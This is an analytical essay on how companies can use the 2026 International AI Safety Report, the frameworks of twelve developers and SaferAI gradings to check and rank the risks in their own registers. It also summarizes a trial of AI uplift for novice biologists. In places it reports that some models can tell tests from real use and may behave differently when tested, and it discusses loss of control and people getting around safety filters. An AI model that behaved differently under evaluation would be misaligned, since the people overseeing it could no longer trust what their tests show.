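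Eighteen companies also commented on the draft, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic could therefore comment on a description of its own tests. This probably helped prevent factual errors, but it may also have softened some of the wording, and readers can't tell from the final text which comments changed it.

The report's dependence on company documents becomes a problem when a company cites the report to support its own conclusions. Suppose Anthropic wrote in a future risk assessment that the *International AI Safety Report* confirms its judgement of Opus 4. A reader who followed the citation would find that the report relies on Anthropic's system card, and so on the same tests Anthropic started from. The report would look like a second source but add no new evidence. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, but it could happen unintentionally,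 for instance when a consultant compiles a list of "external evidence" for a board. The problem arises only for companies whose own documents the report cites. For the firm with the laboratory chatbot, the same finding is outside evidence of what three larger developers did.

The writers have a good reply to the charge that they depend on companies. They had full discretion over the text, and nobody in the writing group lists a developer of leading AI models as an employer. They used this freedom to report the studies that found little or no effect, and the view of some experts that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures are still significant obstacles for novices. They also often had no other sources. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers disclose little of what they know about safety problems that came up during development and how their models did in internal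 tests. Outsiders can't repeat the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the leading companies have more capable systems in-house than the public can use. Without company documents, the writers could hardly have discussed the newest models.

I think this reply is convincing for some claims and not for others. Anthropic's own statement is about the best possible evidence that it released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But when the question is whether the model would have helped novices, or whether the safeguards work, Anthropic has an interest in the answer. The direction of that interest isn't obvious, since a warning makes a product look both dangerous and powerful. Giving the writers full discretion over the wording does not solve this, because they cannot vouch for a test they did not run. For such claims, a company should look for a result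 from someone outside the developer who had access to the model.

### When several reports agree

The *International AI Safety Report*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI involve some of the same people, so a company that finds the same dangers in all three sources does not have three independent confirmations. Yoshua Bengio helps to lead both the report and the panel. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), he was also one of three chairs who drafted the Code's chapter on safety and security, with Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald. Schaake is also a senior adviser to the 2026 report.

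Under that chapter, companies have to consider four risks by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The 2026 report has a section on each, except that it does not treat radiological and nuclear weapons separately. The same person had a leading role each time, so some of the agreement may reflect what he and his close colleagues consider important. If three unconnected teams had arrived at such similar lists, this would be fairly strong evidence that the lists contain the right things.

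The agreement between the three documents is still some evidence for the finding, since six vice-chairs worked on the Code's chapter and over a thousand stakeholders from industry, universities and civil society gave feedback on the Code. To work out how much independent support the finding has, a company can list the primary sources behind it in each document, remove the duplicates and count the rest. If all three documents lead to the same system card, the company has one source, or two if one of them also cites a test by a state institute.

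Documents can also agree that a danger exists without agreeing on its size. The Code lists harmful manipulation, so every company that signs has to assess it. Bengio and colleagues write that in experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but that manipulation with AI is not yet widespread. The Code's drafters were deciding what companies should check, so the listing is not evidence that the harm is common.

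The 2026 report and the EU's AI Act use the term "systemic risks" differently. In the report, it means risks from widespread use of AI across society, such as effects on jobs. In the Act, it refers to large-scale harm from the most capable models, including harm from weapons and cyberattacks. A compliance officer who looked for the Act's systemic risks under that heading in the report would find a section on the labour market.

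### From a test score to a risk

The virology result is probably the most quotable number in the biology section, and it is easy to read too much into it. It suggests that o3 has some of the practical knowledge people normally gain only in a laboratory, but making a weapon also requires equipment, materials and the ability to carry out the procedures. More generally, a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap".

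How much a model's knowledge adds to the risk depends on everything else the person needs. Suppose a project has five steps that must all succeed, and a model raises the chance of success at one step from 20% to 80%. For a trained team with a 90% chance at each of the other steps, the overall chance rises from about 13% to 52%. For a novice with a 20% chance at each of the others, it rises from 0.03% to 0.13%. The model has the same test score and quadruples the chance of success in both cases, but it adds far more risk when the trained team uses it. If the model helped equally with all five steps, the novice's chance would rise to about 33%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI mainly helps experts or beginners, and tests of a single step can't settle that question.

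Test scores can be too high or too low. They can be too high because a model used shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions, or because the questions were in its training data. They can be too low because testers failed to bring out everything the model can do. In cybersecurity, outsiders have reportedly added supporting software to some models and achieved better results than tests before release had shown. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, and may behave differently when tested.

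Bengio and colleagues cite a study that is especially relevant to companies that adapt a model for their own product. Researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or promoting conspiracy theories, but they did about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. A company that trains its customer service assistant to sound friendlier could therefore make it less reliable without much change in its benchmark scores. Another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, found that models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

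### What a report on the whole field leaves out

Many findings describe a large group of products and reveal little about the one a company uses. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which 23% of the highest-performing AI tools for biology had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. The 61.5% is a share of the high-risk tools, so only about 14% of all the top tools were both fully open source and high-risk. In another study, only 3% of 375 AI tools for biology had any safeguards. A biotechnology firm that uses one of these tools therefore shouldn't assume that it has safeguards. The firm can check the tool's documentation and base its decision on that instead of the 3% figure.

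A text that more than 100 experts worked on also tends to blur their disagreements. In the biology section, "some experts" think that practical obstacles still pose significant challenges for novices, while "some experts" think that AI makes weapons development somewhat easier. The reader can't tell how large either group is. The writers claim a high degree of convergence on core findings, but these findings, such as that risk management is improving but still insufficient, are too broad to derive a capability threshold from. If relying on the wrong group of experts would have serious consequences for a company, it should read the papers cited for both views.

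Companies should be just as careful with words for confidence. Bengio and colleagues use terms such as "likely", "plausible" and "substantial uncertainty", but their glossary does not attach a probability to any of them. A company therefore shouldn't convert "likely" into a percentage for its risk register, or rank two risks by which is described in stronger terms. Sentences without any such word can also be less certain than they look. The executive summary states without qualification that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, but its next sentence warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If tests can miss such capabilities, the first statement can't be entirely certain.

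The narrower scope of the 2026 edition can mislead people who search it by keyword. Copyright is outside the scope, but the word appears in a passage on what developers may conceal when they don't disclose their training data. The edition also touches briefly on discrimination, as Computer Weekly notes. The experts did not assess either subject, but someone who finds these passages, and nothing alarming in them, might conclude that they did and found little. For such subjects, a company has to use the 2025 edition or other sources, and trace each finding there in the same way.

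## Checking a company's list of risks against a report

Once a company has established a report's findings, it can compare the report's risks with those on its own list. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* has sections on eight risks, so the comparison table has eight rows. For each of these risks that its list includes, the company records the threshold at which it acts, the test that shows whether it has reached the threshold, the safeguard it then applies, and the person responsible. For each risk its list omits, the company records the reason and who will reconsider the decision.

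The firm with the laboratory chatbot might fill in the rows like this (the thresholds are only examples):

| Risk in the report | Covered? | Threshold | Test | Safeguard | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal use of generated content | Yes, in the terms of use | One confirmed case of fraud | Review of abuse reports | Closing the account | Head of customer service |
| Manipulation | No: the chatbot only answers technical questions from laboratory staff | – | – | – | Head of product, if the firm opens the chatbot to the public |
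| Cyberattacks | Yes: the chatbot writes scripts for equipment | It writes code that breaks into a device | Attack exercise before each update | Filter on requests for code | Head of security |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yes | Beginners do clearly better at harmless stand-in tasks with the chatbot than with the internet alone | Trial with beginners | Filters on questions and answers | Chief scientist |
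| Unreliability | Yes | More than 1 in 200 answers contain a dangerous error | Chemists check a sample of answers | Link to the source of each procedure | Head of product |
| Loss of control | No: the chatbot can't operate equipment or other software | – | – | – | Head of engineering, if the firm connects it to laboratory robots |
| Labour market effects | No: the firm has almost no influence on employment | – | – | – | Chief executive, once a year |
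| Loss of human autonomy | Yes, for over-reliance on the chatbot | Staff miss more than 1 in 10 planted errors | Exercise with planted errors | Regular practice without the chatbot | Head of training |

A threshold also determines how much the firm has to test. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 200 answers contain a dangerous error, the chemists would have to check about 600 answers and find none. If they checked only 50 and the true rate were 1 in 100, they would still find no errors about 60% of the time.

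### What twelve frameworks cover

Bengio and colleagues list the dangers that twelve developers covered in their frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Matching these entries to the report's eight risks takes some judgement, because each company divides up the dangers differently.

| Risk | Frameworks that list it | Count | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal use of generated content | Cohere | 1 | 2 |
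| Manipulation | G42, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA | 3 | up to 8 |
| Cyberattacks | All except Naver | 11 | 11 |
| Biological and chemical risks | All except Cohere | 11 | up to 12 |
| Unreliability | Cohere | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of control | All except Cohere, Meta and NVIDIA | 9 | up to 10 |
| Labour market effects | None | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of human autonomy | None | 0 | 0 |

The count for loss of control depends most on judgement, because only xAI and Naver use the term. Google DeepMind lists misalignment, Magic lists AI systems that copy themselves and adapt, and Microsoft and G42 list systems that operate autonomously. The closest risk that OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon list is the automation of AI research, which could speed up development until people can no longer oversee it. A stricter reader would leave those three out and count six companies. Some entries for other risks are also limited. Anthropic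 listed cyber operations only as "under assessment", Cohere mentions malware but not other cyberattacks, and Magic and G42 list biological but not chemical weapons.

Meta's framework includes a scenario of large-scale fraud and scams, but Meta lists it under cybersecurity, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) points out. The corrected count of frameworks with something on criminal use of generated content is therefore two.

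At least three of the twelve companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) have published newer documents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older Preparedness Framework treated nuclear and radiological risks only as a category for further research, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute. This widens OpenAI's entry without changing the count. Anyone who relies on the entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind should check them against the current versions.

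The EU's Code of Practice probably makes a larger difference. Six of the twelve companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed it by December 2025. Its safety chapter requires them always to consider manipulation and loss of control, even if their own frameworks don't mention these risks. If all six do so, the count for manipulation rises from three to eight. But the chapter applies only to the most capable models, which may not include any of Cohere's. Without Cohere, the counts for biological risks and loss of control would not rise.

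### How SaferAI graded the same frameworks

A company can list a risk and do very little about it. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks in more depth for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In an earlier SaferAI paper, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had adapted practices from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries to AI. Stelling and colleagues turned these proposals into 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

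- risk identification: finding known and unknown risks and working out how each could lead to harm (median score 16%)
- risk analysis and evaluation: deciding how much risk is acceptable and turning that into measurable thresholds (17%)
- risk treatment: applying safeguards and monitoring whether they still work (21%)
- risk governance: settling who decides, who checks the decisions and what the company tells outsiders (20%)

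Researchers scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%, and gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will". One scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. The table gives the results for risk identification, with the weight of each part in brackets.

| Company | Known risks (40%) | Unknown risks (20%) | Risk modelling (40%) | Risk identification | Overall, all four dimensions |
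|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 63% | 0% | 18% | 32% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 38% | 0% | 29% | 26% | 34% |
| Meta | 18% | 0% | 41% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 43% | 0% | 13% | 22% | 20% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 31% | 22% | 16% |
| G42 | 25% | 7% | 15% | 17% | 24% |
| NVIDIA | 18% | 7% | 14% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 25% | 0% | 4% | 12% | 11% |
| Amazon | 13% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 18% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 9% | 7% | 8% |
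| Microsoft | 13% | 0% | 5% | 7% | 18% |
| Naver | 13% | 0% | 4% | 7% | 10% |

For known risks, the researchers looked mainly for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, which make up half of the international report's list. OpenAI's 63% therefore doesn't show whether it deals with fraud or effects on jobs. Risk modelling means working out step by step how a danger could become harm. Meta scores highest on risk modelling because it publishes concrete scenarios, and xAI comes second because it describes five critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon.

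The zeros for unknown risks are partly due to how the researchers categorized companies' practices. Meta holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes and designs new tests if it finds any. Stelling and colleagues credited this under risk treatment, where Meta scores 63% for monitoring new risks after release. Most of the other companies also score low on that measure, at 10% or less.

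A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54% overall, three times the median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that higher scores are feasible, although they concede that a practice that works for one company may not work for another. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had the most capable models at the time, but companies outside this group got the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Those companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Malcolm Murray, who worked on both SaferAI papers, was one of the three chapter leads of the 2026 international report, so agreement between the report and the study is not fully independent.

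### Are aviation and nuclear power a fair standard?

Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A stronger objection is that companies lack the data to estimate some risks precisely. According to Campos and colleagues, the US aviation regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers can work towards that figure because they have decades of data on how parts fail and how accidents unfold. Nobody has comparable data on the steps between a chatbot's answer and a biological weapon, so a company that published a precise probability of the one leading to the other would largely be guessing.

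In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable level of risk, not the manufacturer. Campos and colleagues agree that regulators should do this for AI too, and ask companies to do it only because no regulator has. SaferAI therefore marks AI companies down for not setting a level of risk that aircraft manufacturers don't have to set themselves.

Stelling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that AI companies may need to plan further ahead than other industries. Aviation became safer by learning from accidents, but some harms from AI could be global or irreversible, which would leave little chance to learn from them. This is a good argument for deciding on safeguards in advance. But the data are still missing, and the argument weakens the case for copying methods that came out of accident investigations.

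The objection is strong for numerical limits on risk, where all twelve companies score 0% on the most demanding criterion, but much weaker for governance. Companies need no new science to set up an internal audit or name a person in charge of a risk. They could reach 75% on governance by copying each other's best practices, compared with a median of 20%.

SaferAI also graded documents rather than conduct. A company with good internal practices but a short framework scores badly, and a company can score well even if its threshold is far too high. The study ranks Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, but the Future of Life Institute's index reverses that order because it also considers research and model documentation. The individual criteria are more useful than the ranking for a company checking its own risk register.

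### When a company can leave a risk out

A missing risk is a gap if it applies to the company's product, no other company policy deals with it, and the company could do something about it. If any of these conditions fails, the company may have a good reason to leave the risk out.

Campos and colleagues say a developer should exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model in question, and should document the reason. To score well with SaferAI, a company has to support an exclusion with scientific literature, its own published analysis of the threat, or the judgement of named outside experts. It gets further credit for explaining what would make it start monitoring the risk. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and G42 score above 10% for explaining their exclusions, and five companies score zero.

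According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic left persuasion out of the 2025 version of its policy because, after consulting experts, it concluded that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". Cohere leaves out nuclear and radiological risks and AI systems that copy themselves because it considers studies of these dangers methodologically immature. Neither reason passes the test, because weak evidence of a danger doesn't show that the danger is small. Companies can't set a sensible threshold for something nobody can measure, but they could still put the risk in the register, with a person responsible for it and a date for reviewing the research again.

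OpenAI uses general criteria instead. Its Preparedness Framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These criteria suit a policy on catastrophes, and they help explain why gradual harms such as the loss of human autonomy don't appear in the framework. They also exclude most fraud and sexual imagery made without consent, which already harm many people, so OpenAI needs other policies for those harms.

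**Does another policy cover the risk?** Bengio and colleagues observe that the frameworks put less emphasis on non-consensual intimate imagery and unlawful surveillance, which a company might reasonably cover in its rules for users. The person doing the comparison should check that policy for the same things as in the register: a threshold, a test, a safeguard and a person responsible. A general reference to other policies isn't enough. Google DeepMind, for instance, says its framework complements Google's existing safety practices, which doesn't help a reader find the rule on a particular harm.

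**Can the company do anything about it?** A single developer can barely affect employment across an economy. If it withdrew its product to protect jobs, most customers would probably switch to a competitor. This is a reason not to set a capability threshold for job losses, but it rarely justifies ignoring the subject. A large developer can publish data on which tasks its customers automate, and an employer that buys the product can decide how to retrain its own staff. The argument that one company has little influence also gets weaker as the company grows, so a developer with hundreds of millions of users can't rely on it as easily as the laboratory firm can.

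The strict rule from Campos and colleagues allows only the first of these reasons. A company that relies on another policy, or on its lack of influence, should therefore keep the risk in the register with a note. The rows that fail all these tests are gaps, which the company then has to rank.

### How the comparison goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to match entries by their wording instead of their meaning. Microsoft's framework covers "advanced autonomy", and a hurried reader might mark the report's entry on human autonomy as covered. Microsoft means AI systems that act on their own, while Bengio and colleagues mean people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. To avoid this, the company can write one sentence for each entry describing who gets hurt and how, then compare the sentences.

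A heading can also stay the same while the commitment under it changes. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 compared progress only with "historical rates". Someone who checked only the headings would find the risk covered in both versions, but an outsider could no longer tell what rate would cross the threshold.

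Another mistake is to treat the report's eight risks as a complete list. NVIDIA's framework covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's covers illegal discriminatory outcomes, but the 2026 report has no section on discrimination. If either company cut its register to match the report, it would delete a risk it already manages, so the comparison should only add entries or improve existing ones.

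Finally, a company can add a risk to its register without making anyone responsible for it. Suppose a safety team reads the report, enters "loss of human autonomy" and gives "all teams" as the owner. The register now lists the risk, but no one will pay for a test or notice if things get worse. Campos and colleagues want one person to be personally responsible for each risk. SaferAI scores Microsoft at 75% on this because it gives the responsibility to designated senior executives. Anthropic and NVIDIA get 50%, and seven companies get 10% or less. A company can check a proposed owner by asking whether that person can order a test or delay a release without permission from the team that wants to ship the product.

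### Looking for risks the report leaves out

The easiest place to look for missing risks is in other people's lists. Campos and colleagues recommend published classifications of AI risks, such as the AI Risk Repository, a public database. Other companies' frameworks help too, since a competitor with a similar product has probably thought about similar customers. The company's own staff and users may know of problems that no published list contains. NVIDIA interviews its engineering teams about early warning signs, and a deployer can check its complaints for problems that don't fit any row of its own list.

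Lists can't reveal a danger that nobody has described yet. To find such dangers, Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, which isn't limited to known categories of harm. They want both employees and outsiders to do it, with enough time, expertise and access to the model, and the company to promise not to suppress the outsiders' findings. The team then sorts the results and investigates the serious ones further.

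One example is a model that can read very long texts. If a user pastes in a stack of research papers on dangerous biology, the model can work with knowledge it never learned in training. A developer might miss this by assuming that a model is safe if it learned little about the subject in training. The register already listed biological weapons as a risk, but this route to harm was new, and safeguards that only remove dangerous material from the training data would not block it.

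Stelling and colleagues found no company framework with a clear commitment to search for new kinds of risk before release. OpenAI once had such a commitment in an early version of its Preparedness Framework, which set up a dedicated workstream to add new categories of risk. OpenAI wrote there that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

A company can roughly estimate how many risks it has missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 12 risks and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's risks, so it probably found about half of all the risks, which would put the total at about 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four are still missing. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all risks are equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the obvious risks and miss the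 obscure ones, so the true total is probably higher.

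## Setting priorities from the findings

A company that compares its risk register with a report usually finds more gaps than it has staff to close. To decide where to start, it can estimate how much harm each job would prevent for every week of work:

benefit per week of work = (yearly probability of the harm × loss if it happens × share of the loss the work prevents) ÷ weeks needed

The job with the highest figure comes first. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the effort goes into finding a defensible value for each term.

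### Where the numbers come from

Only the company's own engineers can say how many weeks a job will take. A report can give limited help with the other three terms.

An external assessment can establish that a harm occurs, and often that it is becoming more common, but rarely how often it occurs. Bengio and colleagues describe scammers who used AI-generated voices or videos to get executives to transfer millions, and they show that incident reports involving AI-generated content have risen significantly since 2021. But many fraud victims are too embarrassed to report it, so nobody can calculate a yearly probability from the known cases. One of the few figures from a broad survey is for a different harm. Of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Even this is not a yearly rate, and it doesn't show which products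 the perpetrators used. A company has to estimate its own probability from its abuse reports, closed accounts and customer complaints.

A company should count only the harm its own product adds. If its chatbot refuses to write a scammer's message and the scammer gets the same text from a free model an hour later, the company has prevented very little harm, however good its filter is.

Potential losses also depend on the product. A report may mention a transfer of millions, but the company knows how much money its customers can move and how many of them a scammer could reach.

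Reports are perhaps most useful for estimating what share of a loss a safeguard will prevent, because they lower expectations. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, warning labels raised people's accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most people still failed to spot them. In another, deepfake detection tools did about 50% worse on real deepfakes than on the usual benchmarks. A company that buys such a tool therefore shouldn't use the vendor's benchmark score as its estimate of the share of fraud the tool will prevent.

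### A worked example

A hypothetical company sells a general chatbot and has found two gaps in its protections, one against fraud and one against biological misuse. All the numbers in the table are invented. The losses are in millions of dollars and include losses to people outside the company.

| | Fraud | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 0.5 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Loss | 20 | 10,000 |
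| Share prevented | 10% | 20% |
| Weeks needed | 10 | 40 |
| Benefit per week of work | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.5 |

The work on fraud prevents an expected loss of $1 million a year, or $100,000 for each week of work. The work on biology prevents an expected loss of $2 million to $20 million a year but takes four times as long. The two are equally urgent if the probability of biological misuse is 0.002, and biology comes first if it is higher. The company estimates that probability at 0.001 to 0.01, so the order remains uncertain.

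However, one mistake would cost much more than the other. If the same team does both jobs, starting with fraud delays the biology work by 10 weeks, and starting with biology delays the fraud work by 40 weeks. At a probability of 0.001, starting with biology would be a mistake, but it would add only about $0.4 million in expected losses. At 0.01, starting with fraud would add about $3.1 million. A company that considers the two probabilities equally likely should therefore start with biology.

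A study that narrows the range may be worth doing first, but it takes time. If the company considers 0.001 and 0.01 equally likely, a study that delayed both jobs would be worth doing only if it gave a perfect answer in less than a week. If the company considers 0.001 nine times as likely as 0.01, the average is 0.0019, almost exactly the point where the order of the jobs reverses, and a perfect answer would be worth a delay of about three weeks. A study is therefore most useful when the two jobs are nearly tied, or when other people can run it while the team works on the jobs.

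The filters' effectiveness is also worth studying. If the planned filters prevented 5% of the loss instead of 20%, the order would reverse at a probability of 0.008 instead of 0.002, and fraud would come first across most of the range. The company's own testers could probably find out in a few weeks how easily people get around a filter, whereas nobody can measure the yearly probability of a biological attack that quickly.

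### Why ratings of AI risks are unreliable

The invented range for biology spans a factor of ten, and real estimates may well be less certain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the unsolved problems at each stage of managing AI risks, from planning to safeguards. Several of these affect the formula directly.

Tests of a model's capabilities are the most common kind of evidence, but they don't measure how likely harm is, and there is little guidance on how to estimate that from the results. Researchers have proposed breaking a scenario into steps, estimating how often each step succeeds without AI, and then using test scores to estimate how much AI changes each one. They have applied this method to nine models of cyber risk. In a simple example from Ziosi and colleagues, criminals attack small firms with ransomware, using AI to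 help collect email addresses, write the malicious code and compose convincing messages. Criminals have done all of this without AI for years, so there is some record to compare with. For rare and severe harms there may be no such record, and a company may have to rely on experts' guesses. Ziosi and colleagues note that the limits of using experts this way for advanced AI have been little studied.

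Scores can also create false precision, as Ziosi and colleagues warn, particularly when people use them to compare risks in different fields or to allocate resources, which is what the formula is for. This is a good reason to show managers the range and the point at which the order reverses instead of a single score. Replacing the numbers with words wouldn't solve the problem. On the usual chart of likelihood against impact, fraud might be "likely, moderate" and biological misuse "unlikely, severe". Both could easily fall in the same coloured square, and the chart would omit the weeks of work.

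A safety margin belongs in the decision about whether a risk is acceptable, not in the ranking of risks. If a company raised its estimate for biology to be safe but left the one for fraud alone, the ranking would partly reflect its caution about biology rather than evidence. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to include a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, because a model may improve after its assessment, testers may have missed some of its abilities, and users may get around safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often omit this margin.

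### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent small loss as equal if they have the same average loss. A company can compensate fraud victims, find out how the fraud worked and do better next year. It can't do this after an epidemic, and a developer that releases an open-weight model can't recall it. One remedy, used in older industries, is to sort risks into three groups: those that nothing can justify, those that a company should reduce as far as is reasonably practicable, and those low enough to accept. A company can deal with the first group before it ranks anything, and use the formula only for the second.

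The benefit also depends on whose losses the company counts. Bengio and colleagues describe a market failure in which many of AI's harms fall on third parties, so companies have too little reason to prevent them. Suppose the company in the example would pay only $1 million of the $20 million that fraud victims lose. If it counted only its own costs, the benefit of the fraud work would fall from 0.1 to 0.005. The distortion can be even larger for catastrophes, because a company worth $500 million can't lose more than that, however much damage an attack does. The top of the range for biology would then fall from 0.5 to 0.025. A company that wants to know what its products do to other people should enter the whole loss and record its own share in a separate column.

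Ziosi and colleagues give discrimination and human rights violations as examples of harms that are hard to express in money, and they question whether anyone can sensibly add these to economic damage or physical injury. They also leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Some industries accept a higher risk in one place if they achieve at least an equal reduction elsewhere. This is harder to defend when the people who benefit are not the ones who face the added danger, as when a biased system prevents more fraud but wrongly refuses some people loans.

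Finally, the formula assumes that each job affects one risk, so a company that ranks every row of its register separately can undervalue a job that reduces several. For example, an identity check for new customers might deter both scammers and people looking for help with weapons. Suppose it takes 20 weeks and prevents 8% of the loss from each risk, and the probability of biological misuse is 0.002. The check scores 0.04 for fraud and 0.08 for biology, both below the 0.1 that each of the original jobs scores. But its combined score is 0.12, so it should come first.

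Risks can also make each other worse. If a company uses an AI system to defend its network, an attacker who takes over the system may disable that defence. The loss from the attack then includes everything the system was protecting.

### The evidence dilemma inside a company

When the evidence for a risk is weak, companies and policymakers face the same "evidence dilemma" of acting too early or waiting too long, but their positions differ in a few ways.

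A company can usually reverse a decision more easily than a government can. Major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and implement, whereas a company can relax a filter in its next update. Acting early should therefore be less risky for a company. But a safeguard can become entrenched in a company too, because it acquires a team, a budget and a place in customer contracts, and few managers want to be responsible for removing a protection against biological weapons. It helps to write down at the start what result would lead the company to remove the safeguard.

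A company can also produce some of the missing evidence itself. Waiting for evidence makes sense only if someone is doing the research; otherwise, it amounts to deciding not to act. Bengio and colleagues describe studies of how AI affects weapons development as rare, expensive and constrained by law, so a company that decides to wait should be able to name the study it is waiting for, or commission one.

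The case for precaution is strongest when a safeguard takes a long time to build. If the work on biology takes 40 weeks and the company starts only once the danger is beyond doubt, customers will spend most of a year using a model the company knows is dangerous. The best models also improve noticeably from month to month, so a result that reassured the company when it planned the work may no longer apply by the time the work is finished.

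There is also a serious case against spending on risks with weak evidence. Anyone can move a scenario up the ranking by making the imagined loss larger. Suppose an employee proposes a disaster that would cost a trillion dollars, and the same 40 weeks of work would prevent 20% of the loss. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, the work scores 0.05 and ranks below fraud. At 1 in 10,000, it scores 0.5 and ranks well above it. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened, while fraud and fake intimate images already have victims. Stronger filters may also hinder legitimate research, since much of the knowledge that could help with a biological weapon is also useful in medicine. Bengio and colleagues point out that many safeguards against biological misuse have not been thoroughly tested, so the benefit of the work may be as speculative as the danger.

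This objection is stronger against some precautions than others. A large imagined loss shouldn't be enough to include a scenario in the ranking without some evidence that the route to harm exists, such as a test in which the model helped with a difficult step. Biological misuse meets this standard, but many scenarios with larger imagined losses don't. A company can then prefer precautions that are easy to undo or that also protect against better-documented harms.

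### The safeguards of 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI faced this choice in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help with biological weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it wrote that it still didn't know whether the model required them. The rule doesn't require an estimate of probability or loss. In terms of the worked example, Anthropic acted as if the probability were near the top of the range until tests showed otherwise.

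AI Safety Level 2, the previous level of protection, included training models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and defending against opportunistic attempts to steal a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). Level 3 was meant to make misuse harder and to protect the weights from sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to prepare these measures because it expected that later models might need them, although Claude Sonnet 3.7, its newest model at the time, didn't. Starting early made the long lead times less of a problem. Protecting the weights probably also helps against other risks, since a thief could run a stolen model without Anthropic's filters and use it for cyberattacks as well as biological weapons.

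OpenAI took much the same approach with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* doesn't give how long the work took at either company or what share of misuse the safeguards prevent. So an outsider can judge whether the precaution was reasonable given the uncertainty, but not whether it was the best use of the companies' time.

### A trial with 153 novices

The largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices in a real biology laboratory appeared in February 2026, two weeks after the international report. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the trial, so it is very probably the unfinished study that Bengio and colleagues mentioned. The funders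 advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial tested roughly what people could do without them.

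For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The trial mainly measured how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The virus was a common laboratory one carrying a fluorescent marker. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

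| Result | With AI | Internet only | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | No |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% | Narrowly not |
| Completed the cell task, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | Yes |

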